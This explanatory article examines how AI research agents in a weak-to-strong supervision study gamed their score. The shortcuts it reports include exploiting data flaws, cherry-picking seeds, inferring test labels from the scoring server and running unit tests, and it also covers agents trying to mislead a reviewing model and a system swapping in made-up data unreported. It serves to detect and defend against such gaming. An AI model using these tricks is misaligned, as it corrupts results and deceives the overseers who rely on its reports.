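An agent that can see its PGR may learn to raise it without finding a better training method. Wen and colleagues caught their agents using five shortcuts of this kind. The team had predicted none of them, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Three exploited flaws in the math and coding data that let an agent work out the labels from the test questions. The other two exploited the scoring server, so they would work with any data, including the chat preference data behind the 0.97 score.

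### Flaws in the data

In the math testbed, where the model judges whether a solution is correct, one agent noticed that the most common final answer to a problem was usually right. Suppose eight solutions to a problem end in 42, 42, 42, 42, 17, 36, 51 and 60. Correct reasoning always leads to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones, so the four solutions ending in 42 are probably correct. According to Anthropic, the agent skipped the teacher and told the strong model to always choose the most common answer.

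PGR rose because counting answers is more reliable than judging a single solution. Counting could beat the ceiling, since the ceiling model also judges solutions one at a time. A PGR above 1 is therefore a warning sign. An experimenter can check for this shortcut by keeping only one solution to each test problem. A method that reads the solutions should do about as well as before, while counting falls to 50% accuracy.

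The coding data had a different flaw. Its programs came from several language models, some of which wrote correct programs more often than others. An agent worked out how to group the programs by author and which groups were mostly correct. Suppose models A and B each wrote half of the programs, and 70% of A's are correct compared with 30% of B's. The labels are balanced overall, but calling all of A's programs correct and all of B's incorrect is 70% accurate. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, that accuracy gives a PGR of 0.5.

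Identifying the better author takes very little supervision. A teacher that is right about 60% of programs would mark 54% of author A's programs as correct and 46% of author B's, and this difference is easy to see over a few thousand programs. An experimenter can detect the shortcut by looking at each author's programs separately, because a method that uses it will give nearly all of them the same verdict. Removing the shortcut requires equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs from every author at every difficulty level.

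Agents also wrote and ran *unit tests*, short programs that run a piece of code on sample inputs and check the outputs. Running a program is a more reliable check than either model's judgment, so PGR rose even though neither the teacher nor the student contributed anything. This shortcut can be detected from the logs, which record the agent running the programs that the student should be judging. Preventing it is harder, since agents need to run code to train models.

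Running unit tests counts as cheating in this experiment because the coding data stands in for work that people can't check, and testing the programs removes the difficulty that the researchers wanted to study. The same tests would be helpful if the goal were just to find out whether a program worked.

Wen and colleagues kept the math and coding data out of the search because of these three shortcuts. Rebalancing the data would have removed only the patterns they knew about, and their out-of-distribution test sets did not reveal the shortcuts because the same patterns held there.

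### Picking lucky seeds

Because a student's score depends slightly on its random seed, agents tried many seeds and kept the student with the highest PGR. In an extreme case, an agent used that student to train new students, picked the best of those, and repeated.

Much of the gain from picking a seed is luck. Suppose that an agent submits predictions from 100 equally good students, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test of 1,000 questions. As the previous section calculated, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, or 0.063 of PGR when the gap is 20 points. The best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winning PGR would be inflated by

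2.5 × 0.063 ≈ 0.16

More attempts add surprisingly little. The best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard errors too high, an inflation of 0.20.

The true figure should be smaller, because the students all answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, and only the questions on which they differ affect the choice. If *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of two students gets right, *n* is the number of questions and *G* is the gap, the inflation is roughly

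2.5 × √(d / 2n) / G

| Share of questions that only one of two students gets right | Inflation of the best of 100 PGRs |
|---|---|
| 32% (independent errors) | 0.16 |
| 15% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.06 |

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this kind of agreement among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from large automated searches were also very similar to one another. They suggest this similarity is one reason the ImageNet test set remained useful after almost a decade of reuse. When another group built a new version of the test set, nearly all models scored lower, but those that did better on the old version generally did better on the new one too. Students that differ only in their random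 seed probably agree even more than those classifiers did.

The calculation also assumes that all 100 students are equally good. In a real search, some methods are much better than others, and the winner often scores highest because it is better, which reduces the inflation further.

Some chosen seeds score well by luck, but others produce students that really are a little more accurate, and when agents build on those students, the next generation can inherit the advantage. The server uses the true labels to compute scores, so choosing students by score lets those labels guide the training, even though no student sees them. The final student may also do better on new questions, but the method that produced it relies on more than weak supervision.

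This shortcut appears in the submission history as a series of methods that differ only in their seeds. The best check is to rerun the whole method with seeds chosen in advance and no access to the server. If the original score depended on picking the seeds that scored best, the new score should be lower. A method can legitimately use many seeds. The agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 averages 16 students, which is fine as long as those 16 weren't chosen by their scores.

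### Inferring test labels

An agent can also use the server to look up labels. It submits its predictions, changes one answer from A to B, and submits them again. If PGR goes up, the right answer is B, and if PGR goes down, it is A. Wen and colleagues found that agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test question and looked up the labels for the five most uncertain questions this way.

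With 1,000 questions, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If the gap is 20 points, PGR rises by 0.1 / 20 = 0.005. Five labels therefore add at most 0.025 per round, when all five predictions were wrong. If the agent was close to guessing on these questions, about half of its predictions would already be right, so the average gain would be about 0.0125.

A round like this takes almost no compute because it involves no training, and an agent can repeat it. Going from a PGR of 0.23 to 0.97 takes 0.74 / 0.005 = 148 more correct answers. If half of the predictions an agent tested were wrong, it could reach 0.97 by testing about 300 of them, without improving its student.

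An agent can also inflate its score without testing questions one at a time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which the attacker submits many files of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept file agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random files and a test of 1,000 questions, the vote would get about 71% of the answers right. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, that is a PGR of 0.57, but the same procedure would score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final file scored well on those 4,000 but did no better than guessing on the rest.

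Looking up individual labels is easy to detect, because the server receives files that are identical except for one answer. It could reject any file too similar to an earlier one. The random files in Blum and Hardt's attack would pass that check, although their scores near 50% would look odd coming from an agent with a trained student.

### Why 0.97 is a selected score

Researchers normally use a *validation set* to choose between methods and a separate *test set* to measure the one they chose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The same questions were therefore used both to select the winning method and to produce its score of 0.97. Repeated scoring inflates such a score even if every submission is honest. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their August project, in which the best result was the highest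 of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Luck can't explain most of the agents' lead, however. Even if the roughly 400 training runs in the search had all produced equally good students with independent errors, the best PGR would have been only about 0.19 too high. Subtracting that leaves 0.78, still far above the human score of 0.23. Label inference could produce a much larger false gain, so it matters more whether the researchers caught it.

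Anthropic replies that the shortcuts don't invalidate the results, because the researchers detected them and disqualified the entries. Disqualification deals with the known cases but not with shortcuts that nobody noticed, and the agents had already used several that nobody expected. It also doesn't correct the selection among honest entries. The agents shared findings and code, so an honest method could include a setting that another agent had chosen using leaked labels. Removing the other agent's entry wouldn't remove that setting from the honest method.

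Other automated research systems also choose results by their test scores, sometimes by design. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research projects and write them up. Both systems rate their own experiments to decide which to develop or report. The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by performance, then reversed the test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiments.

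| Experiment chosen, over 200 trials | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half of the time when that experiment had the best test score. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system trained on test data, so the problem was in how The AI Scientist v2 selected experiments. To check for training on test data, they had corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels, which limits a legitimate method to about 80% or 70% accuracy. But four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100%.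 In those runs, the system had replaced the supplied data with a subset of it or with made-up data, and its papers didn't always mention this.

Deliberately making some of the scoring server's labels wrong could also help expose agents that infer labels from the server. A student model trained without those labels should usually predict something else. If a submission matches many of the wrong labels, the agent probably got them from the server.

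### Limiting what the server reveals

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of submissions. The earlier illustrative numbers help explain why Wen and colleagues found that only a cap of about 10 worked. The label-inference column assumes that the agent submits its predictions once, uses each remaining submission to test one answer, and finds that half of those answers are wrong.

| Submissions allowed | Inflation from picking the luckiest, with independent errors | Average gain from inferring labels |
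|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Capping submissions at 10 nearly eliminates label inference, but picking the best of 10 noisy scores still inflates PGR by more than half as much as picking the best of 100. The cap also has to apply to the whole team, since nine agents with 10 submissions each have 90 between them.

A commenter on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, gives an example of a submission cap that failed. The commenter had Claude write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons, allowed it 20 scored submissions, and told it that a separate hidden test set would determine the true score. Claude still used its last 13 submissions on the same algorithm with different random seeds, which was a poor use of a limited budget.

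Another option is to return a coarser score. Rounding usually hides the effect of one changed answer, but Blum and Hardt show that it doesn't stop their attack unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions this is 3.2 percentage points, or 0.16 of PGR with a 20-point gap. An agent would then see only about seven different scores between 0 and 1 and would miss most real improvements.

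Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain the underlying problem in terms of information. They study a *holdout*, meaning data that researchers keep back for testing. A holdout gives a fair estimate for any method that someone chose without using it. Once the choice depends on earlier scores, that guarantee no longer applies. If the earlier replies contain *k* bits of information, they could have led the researcher to as many as 2ᵏ different methods. If each of those methods has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the researcher ends up with a misleading one is at most

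2ᵏ × β

An exact score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it contains up to 10 bits. A hundred scores contain up to 1,000 bits, which is enough to write down the correct answer to every question, while ten scores contain at most 100 bits. A server that only replies whether a method beats a target, and nearly always replies "no", reveals much less than one bit each time. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout.

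Their other procedure, Thresholdout, compares a method's results on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the procedure returns a figure with random noise added. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the researcher doesn't overfit too many times. The weak-to-strong agents have no true labels for their training data, so the server would need two labelled test sets, one for reporting scores and the other for checking them.

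Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is easier to add to a scoring server. The server stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by at least a fixed margin, the server returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it returns the old score again. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported accuracy can change at most 20 times as it rises from 60% to 80%, however many files the agents submit.

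An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with √(k/n), where *k* is now the number of submissions. The Ladder's grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, which is much better for large tests but too weak a guarantee to be useful for small ones. With 400 submissions and 1,000 questions, the cube root is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap in the example. The empirical results are more encouraging. The Ladder resisted the random-file attack in Blum and Hardt's simulation, and when they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

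Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring a larger improvement when two submissions differ on more questions. This suits honest competitors but helps an agent that is looking up labels. Under their formula, correcting two answers is enough to get a new score, though correcting one falls just short. A fixed margin of 10 answers would be safer.

The server should also keep a single best score for the whole team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one competitor uses *M* accounts, the Ladder needs about *M* times as much test data to stay equally accurate. Nine agents that share findings are much like one competitor with nine accounts.

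The Ladder's main drawback is that agents learn nothing from results that fall short of the best. In an ablation study, an agent would get the same reply whether removing a component made no difference or ruined the method. This would make it harder for agents to remove useless parts, so their methods might become more complicated.

### Keeping a final test set

These server limits don't help with the flaws in the math and coding data. A method that counts answers scores high on its first submission and would keep doing so on new questions from the same source. A final test set that contains the same patterns would also give it a high score. The final set does reveal inflation from lucky seeds and inferred labels, because the search couldn't adapt to its questions.

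Kaggle ranks competitors on a public part of the test data during the competition and on a private part at the end. *Scientist World* (2026) applies the same system to research agents, with two evaluations of roughly equal size. Agents can use one as they work, and the other tests their final method when they announce that they have finished. A large difference between the results is a sign of overfitting or a shortcut.

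The final set remains a test set only if nobody uses it to choose between methods. If researchers try ten finished methods on it and report the best score, that selection can inflate the score too. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using three separate evaluations. Their agents improved a score on several benchmarks, and the researchers used a held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method in simulated conversations not used in the search or the choice.

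Some evidence supports using separate data for the search and the final choice. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on research agents that enter machine-learning competitions, argues that using one validation set for both causes more overfitting as the search gets longer. It cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its test score increased the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the submission with the highest validation score was often not the best one available. Part of that increase is probably luck, though, because the same test score was used to choose the submission and to award the medals.

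A separate final test leaves fewer questions for the search. If an experimenter splits 1,000 questions into two halves, the standard error of a PGR of 1 in the running example rises from 0.063 to 0.09 on each half, so picking lucky seeds inflates the score more during the search. Collecting more questions is better than dividing a small set. The experimenter should also rerun the complete method for the final test, because a student that an agent has already produced by selecting winning seeds may have real gains that came from the true labels.

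### Reading the code and logs

Reading the code is the most direct way to find a method that counts answers or runs unit tests. In Chen and colleagues' project, a model checked the agents' code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another check compared the code with the agent's written description. Approval applied only to the exact version checked, so an agent couldn't get a harmless version approved and then change it.

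Code alone is less useful for catching lucky seeds, because each run can look reasonable and the problem is visible only in the sequence of submissions. Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help by asking a language model to find four kinds of research flaw, first from the finished paper and then from the paper with its code and logs. Accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%. For experiments selected by test performance, it rose from 53.5% to 70%.

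With the code and logs, the model flagged 67% of the projects that had this selection problem and 27% of those that didn't. If 50 of 1,000 submissions came from picking lucky seeds, an auditor with those rates would catch about 34 and wrongly flag more than 250 others. Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better, but someone still has to review the flagged cases. Chen and colleagues had a model review each suspicious record in full after the runs, and it confirmed cheating in 2.4% of submissions.

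People can easily miss these problems without help. In the Arcadia Impact project, teams of four to six Claude agents each produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours, and their descriptions became harder to understand as the work went on. The researcher in charge of one run thought it had gone well and all the agents had done useful work. The team then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were trying to do. One agent had stopped using its practice score and was optimising the held-out score directly. Another had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. It described this openly, but the researchers warn that an agent could also lie.

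## Testing the methods on new datasets and models

A method that uses no shortcut may still work only on the data and models that the agents used to develop it. A *transfer test* checks for this by applying the finished method to a dataset or pair of models that the agents didn't use during the search.

### Harder questions for the same task

Each of the three testbeds has an out-of-distribution test set. The one for the chat data doesn't test transfer, because the scoring server included its questions in every PGR it returned, and the agents could adapt their methods to them as easily as to the rest.

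On the math and coding data, Wen and colleagues found that methods that used shortcuts also scored high out of distribution. The team had changed the questions for these tests, but the shortcuts depended on how it had collected the solutions.

Choosing the most common answer works whenever the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. For example, language models might solve an easy problem 70% of the time and a hard one 25% of the time. If the most common wrong answer to the hard problem comes up 10% of the time, the most common answer is correct for both problems. Balancing the labels can strengthen this shortcut. If half of the solutions to every problem are correct, a wrong answer can at most tie with the correct one, and only if every incorrect solution gives that same answer.

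Running unit tests works at any difficulty. Grouping programs by author works on harder problems as long as the same models write the better programs for both easy and hard problems.

An out-of-distribution test can therefore expose only shortcuts that depend on something the experimenter changed. It could catch the author shortcut only if the test programs came from models that wrote none of the training programs.

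### New tasks

Wen and colleagues also took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to math and coding. Anthropic gives the scores:

| Dataset | Best method | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | below 0 |

The best method recovered almost as much of the performance gap on math as on chat, where it scored 0.97. On coding it recovered about half as much, which was still double the human baseline. The other method did well on math, but on coding the student performed worse than its teacher.

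Wen and colleagues explain that the method that failed relies heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which are much weaker on code than on math. This can push PGR below 0. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the zero-shot answers are right only 52% of the time. A method that follows the zero-shot answers wherever they conflict with the teacher's ends up near 52%, for a PGR of (52 − 60) / 20 = −0.4. If the zero-shot answers were right 75% of the time, the same method would have a PGR of about (75 − 60) / 20 = 0.75.

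A small labelled sample can give some warning of this. With 100 labelled examples, the standard error of the strong model's accuracy is about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 52% from 75% but not from 60%.

Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to retune hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove components. This is reasonable, because a learning rate that suits one dataset may ruin training on another, and that failure would reveal little about the method's underlying idea. But if they scored the settings against true labels, the results depend partly on information that someone supervising a superhuman model would not have. They don't report how many settings they tried or how they chose between them, so the 0.94 and 0.47 measure how well the methods work after tuning, not on first use.

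Tuning a method can also be hard to distinguish from modifying it. Overlap density, for example, adds up four scores with adjustable weights, and setting a weight to zero removes that score.

The results are also harder to interpret because math and coding are the two datasets with known flaws. Neither transferred method was designed to exploit these flaws, but a student could still learn by accident to recognise the authors whose programs are more often correct. The ceiling model can learn the same thing, so this could raise or lower PGR. Repeating the coding test with labels balanced for every author would settle the question for coding.

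### A production model

The most demanding test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, with the company's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The technical post says the trial used the EM method, but the announcement does not say so. If the post is correct, the method that reached 0.97 has not been tested on a production model.

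Wen and colleagues blame the strong model's preference margins, which were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. In the earlier worked example, the strong model's log-odds of −0.85 outweighed the 0.56 from the teacher's vote for reply A. If the strong model's log-odds had been only −0.1, the sum would have been 0.46, or a 61% chance that A is better, so the label would still have favoured A. When nearly all the margins are this small, the method rarely overturns a label and gives much the same result as plain training.

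Wen and colleagues measured the margins only by making the model choose between A and B with a single token. They did not try letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the text of each reply. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's preferences, and that the method has no fundamental limit at this scale. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. A practitioner would also have no way of knowing in advance which prompt format would work.

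The trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show which one caused the failure. Testing a larger student on the original chat data would isolate the effect of the model. Wen and colleagues expect problems when methods move from small models to large ones and also from large to small, since a method that agents develop on a large model may depend on zero-shot answers that a small model can't provide.

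Production use also adds requirements that PGR doesn't measure, such as hardware efficiency and compatibility with existing systems. The CCS method, for example, needs 32 answers for each prediction, two from each of its 16 students.

### Replications and other models

No other team appears to have published a rerun of the released testbed or results for the agents' methods on another pair of models, so the only evidence on how these methods transfer comes from the team that ran the search.

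EleutherAI's experiments from 2024 would be a convenient starting point for a replication. They used almost the same teacher, a student twice as large from a different developer, and 21 datasets for which the results of plain training are public. The description-length curriculum would need 21 training runs, one per dataset, while the CCS method would need 336.

Related work suggests that results could vary a lot between models. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose public training data to improve a model in five subjects at once. The agents saw their scores on one set of benchmarks, and the researchers judged the final models on another. One of the three base models was Qwen3-4B-Base, the strong student in the Anthropic experiment.

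The most successful agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised the hidden medical score by 4.3 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, 14.8 on Ministral-3-3B and 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B. These figures are for the version of each model with the best visible scores. The agent had an advantage over a fixed method because it could choose different data for each model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it also raised the coding score by 6.9 points, but the math score fell by 4.4. An average over subjects would hide that loss.

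### The August 2026 study

The closest follow-up is the August project by Chen and colleagues, which had agents search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. A revised version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), omits the word "reliably" from the title. The project doesn't test the April methods, because it involves no weak teacher, but it does test whether agents that hill-climb on a score can find methods that work beyond that score.

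The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on it for up to 48 hours.

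Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark resembles PGR, with the untrained model in place of the teacher and a perfect score in place of the ceiling:

share of headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 33%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

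According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence than the April experiment that the methods transfer across model sizes, although even the largest of these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

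The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and rates the result from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The selected methods did better than no training on almost every failure. For two failures, the researchers tested methods from different parts of the leaderboard as well:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
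|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the improvement, and those at the top added little or no more. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to establish this. If the same holds for weak-to-strong supervision, much of the increase in score towards 0.97 may not carry over to other data. Testing some mid-ranked methods on other data alongside the best one would show whether this is the case.

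As a side effect, the selected methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, math or instruction-following, but with their sample sizes, a drop had to reach roughly 11 to 13 points to fail the check.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human score. On three of the seven, no human method that passed the capability checks scored above zero.

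The comparison is broader than the one in April but still lopsided. The researchers submitted a proposal and never saw a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average, compared with 20% for six researchers, but that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

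An agent is much cheaper than a researcher per hour, but the difference in total cost can be smaller because several agents run for longer. Chen and colleagues put an agent at about $4 an hour and a researcher at $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the GPUs, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

As in the jailbreak test, starting from a human idea didn't help. Across all seven failures, 30 runs that began with a human proposal scored similarly to 30 that didn't.

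Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved confirmed cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal (some cases fell into more than one category). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the researchers reported.

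The April experiment has no comparable rate, so these figures can't show whether cheating became rarer. The monitor also read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions. It would probably catch less cheating by agents that hid their intentions.

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a team that could see only one, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model worse on the first and barely changed it on the second. The method would have scored zero under the usual geometric mean.

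The researchers then repeated the test on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on one benchmark, 24.2% on another and 79.2% on the third. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three unseen benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

The August result is the strongest evidence that the weak-to-strong search may have overfitted, because the April agents also optimised a score for a single task. But the chat score combined four data sources, which should have reduced overfitting, and the best method's score of 0.94 on math shows that at least one method was not specific to chat. The failures on coding and Sonnet 4 fit the August result better. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets and domains.

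Chen and colleagues also had teams of 12 agents work for a week on two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. Methods that made the model refuse harmless requests could score higher on the combined measure. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, while one that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal scored 48.0.

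In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comes closer to a weaker system aligning a stronger one, but the early Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet. It had also already received some alignment training, and the experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the final result.

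### When the most prominent feature isn't the truth

Several of the April methods depend on what the strong model already represents, so they could fail on data where something other than the right answer stands out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether CCS and similar techniques fail in this way on Llama 3.1 models in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

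In one experiment, the researchers added features unrelated to correctness, such as sycophantic wording or unusual punctuation, to solutions to grade-school math problems. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was most prominent. The researchers then used real data that could be sorted in two competing ways. Most methods sorted a set of political claims by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly specified truth. With online comments, toxicity had a similar effect.

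The CCS loss doesn't distinguish between such judgements. The agents' version also uses the weak teacher's labels, which might help. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the probe follows a feature unrelated to the truth. The two will agree on about half the examples, and the labels they agree on will be right only 60% of the time, no better than the teacher alone. An agreement rate near 50% is therefore a warning sign, and an experimenter can check for it without true labels.

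The warning fails if the teacher follows the same feature, as a small model judging political claims might well do.

Canavan and colleagues found two other problems. Methods often did worse when one class was rare, such as when nearly all the computer commands in a training set were safe. This weakness doesn't show up on the chat data, because each pair of replies appears in both orders, which makes the classes equal in size. The methods were also often as confident about political opinions as about math, though opinions have no correct answer. One technique marked every liberal opinion as correct.

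It sometimes helped to combine several probes or add labelled examples from an easier task, but no technique did well on all three problems. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show that the agents' methods would fail. The results do show what kind of dataset a transfer test should include. The researchers also warn that these techniques could fail without anyone noticing, because people most want to use them where there are no true labels to check accuracy against.

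### Research without a clear score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a good solution could help automate other research. The company suggests using weak-to-strong methods to train models to judge work that has no score like PGR, and gives the example of deciding the scope of a research project.

In that example, people or a weaker model would give imperfect ratings to a set of project plans. A weak-to-strong method would train Claude on those ratings, ideally making it a better judge than the raters. The trained model could then score new plans, and agents could optimise for its scores. Anthropic says this depends on finding much better methods that generalise across domains, and the results on coding and Sonnet 4 show that the agents haven't found such a method yet.

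In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith recommends a similar order of work. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and proposes doing a lot of it to help automate more conceptual research safely.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this step could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. They are concerned about what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour after release. Developers might train an agent on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over.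 But they can't check whether it did unless they can judge the harder task.

Nobody could calculate PGR on the tasks where Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong supervision methods, because those tasks have no true labels. Researchers would have to infer from results on math or chat that a method also works on research plans, but the best method lost half its score just by moving from math to coding.

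"Systematically flawed" supervision harms the strong model much more than supervision with random mistakes. For example, if human raters consistently prefer ambitious plans to sound ones, and the strong model can predict that preference, weak-to-strong training may teach it the same preference.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results that share assumptions. Suppose that ten papers each halve the odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would bring the probability down to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption, and there is still a 20% chance that it is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the probability is about 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share such assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose the error, but here people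 might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

They expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than human errors, partly because training on human approval removes mainly the errors that reviewers notice. They classify Wen and colleagues' experiment as an early stage of automation, in which people still choose the metric and agents only optimise it. The danger grows when agents also design the metrics, because a flawed metric would affect every method optimised against it.

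The objection is that people couldn't tell whether a weak-to-strong method had succeeded on a fuzzy task or only appeared to. This doesn't show that the methods would fail on such tasks. A strong model might have learned a great deal about what makes a good research plan, and a method that elicits that knowledge could outperform its raters.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test that would narrow the gap. One uses tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would supply the weak labels and experts the true ones, so PGR would again be well defined, and the errors in the weak labels would be human. The other uses completed research projects whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff. Researchers could run both tests on weak-to-strong methods now. Success would make Anthropic's plan more credible, but it wouldn't show whether the methods work on questions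 that no expert can judge.

### A procedure for transfer tests

An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent's method will work elsewhere can follow these steps.

1. **Reserve the transfer data before the search starts.** Include at least one different task and one dataset with a prominent but irrelevant feature, such as political leaning. Store the data where the agents can't read it, and tell them that a final test exists. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the very examples that determined its score, and a paragraph disclosing a held-out test ended this.

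2. **Let the agents search on several datasets.** Combine the PGRs with a geometric mean, and give a score of zero to any method that falls below the teacher on one of them. With scores of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.47, Anthropic's best method would get 0.75. The method that failed on coding would get zero.

3. **Freeze the method.** Fix the code, the number of seeds and the hyperparameters, or write down a rule for setting the hyperparameters that uses only weak labels. Freeze two or three methods from the middle of the leaderboard as well.

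4. **Measure the reference points on each new dataset.** These are the teacher, the untrained student, plain training, the best human-tuned method and the ceiling, with several seeds for each trained model. Drop the dataset if the teacher is no better than guessing or the gap is only a few points. Check for shortcuts by changing how the answers were collected as well as the questions.

5. **Change one thing at a time.** Start with a new dataset and the original models. Then return to the original data and replace the student, then the teacher. Combine the changes only after that, so that a failure like the one on Sonnet 4 has an identifiable cause.

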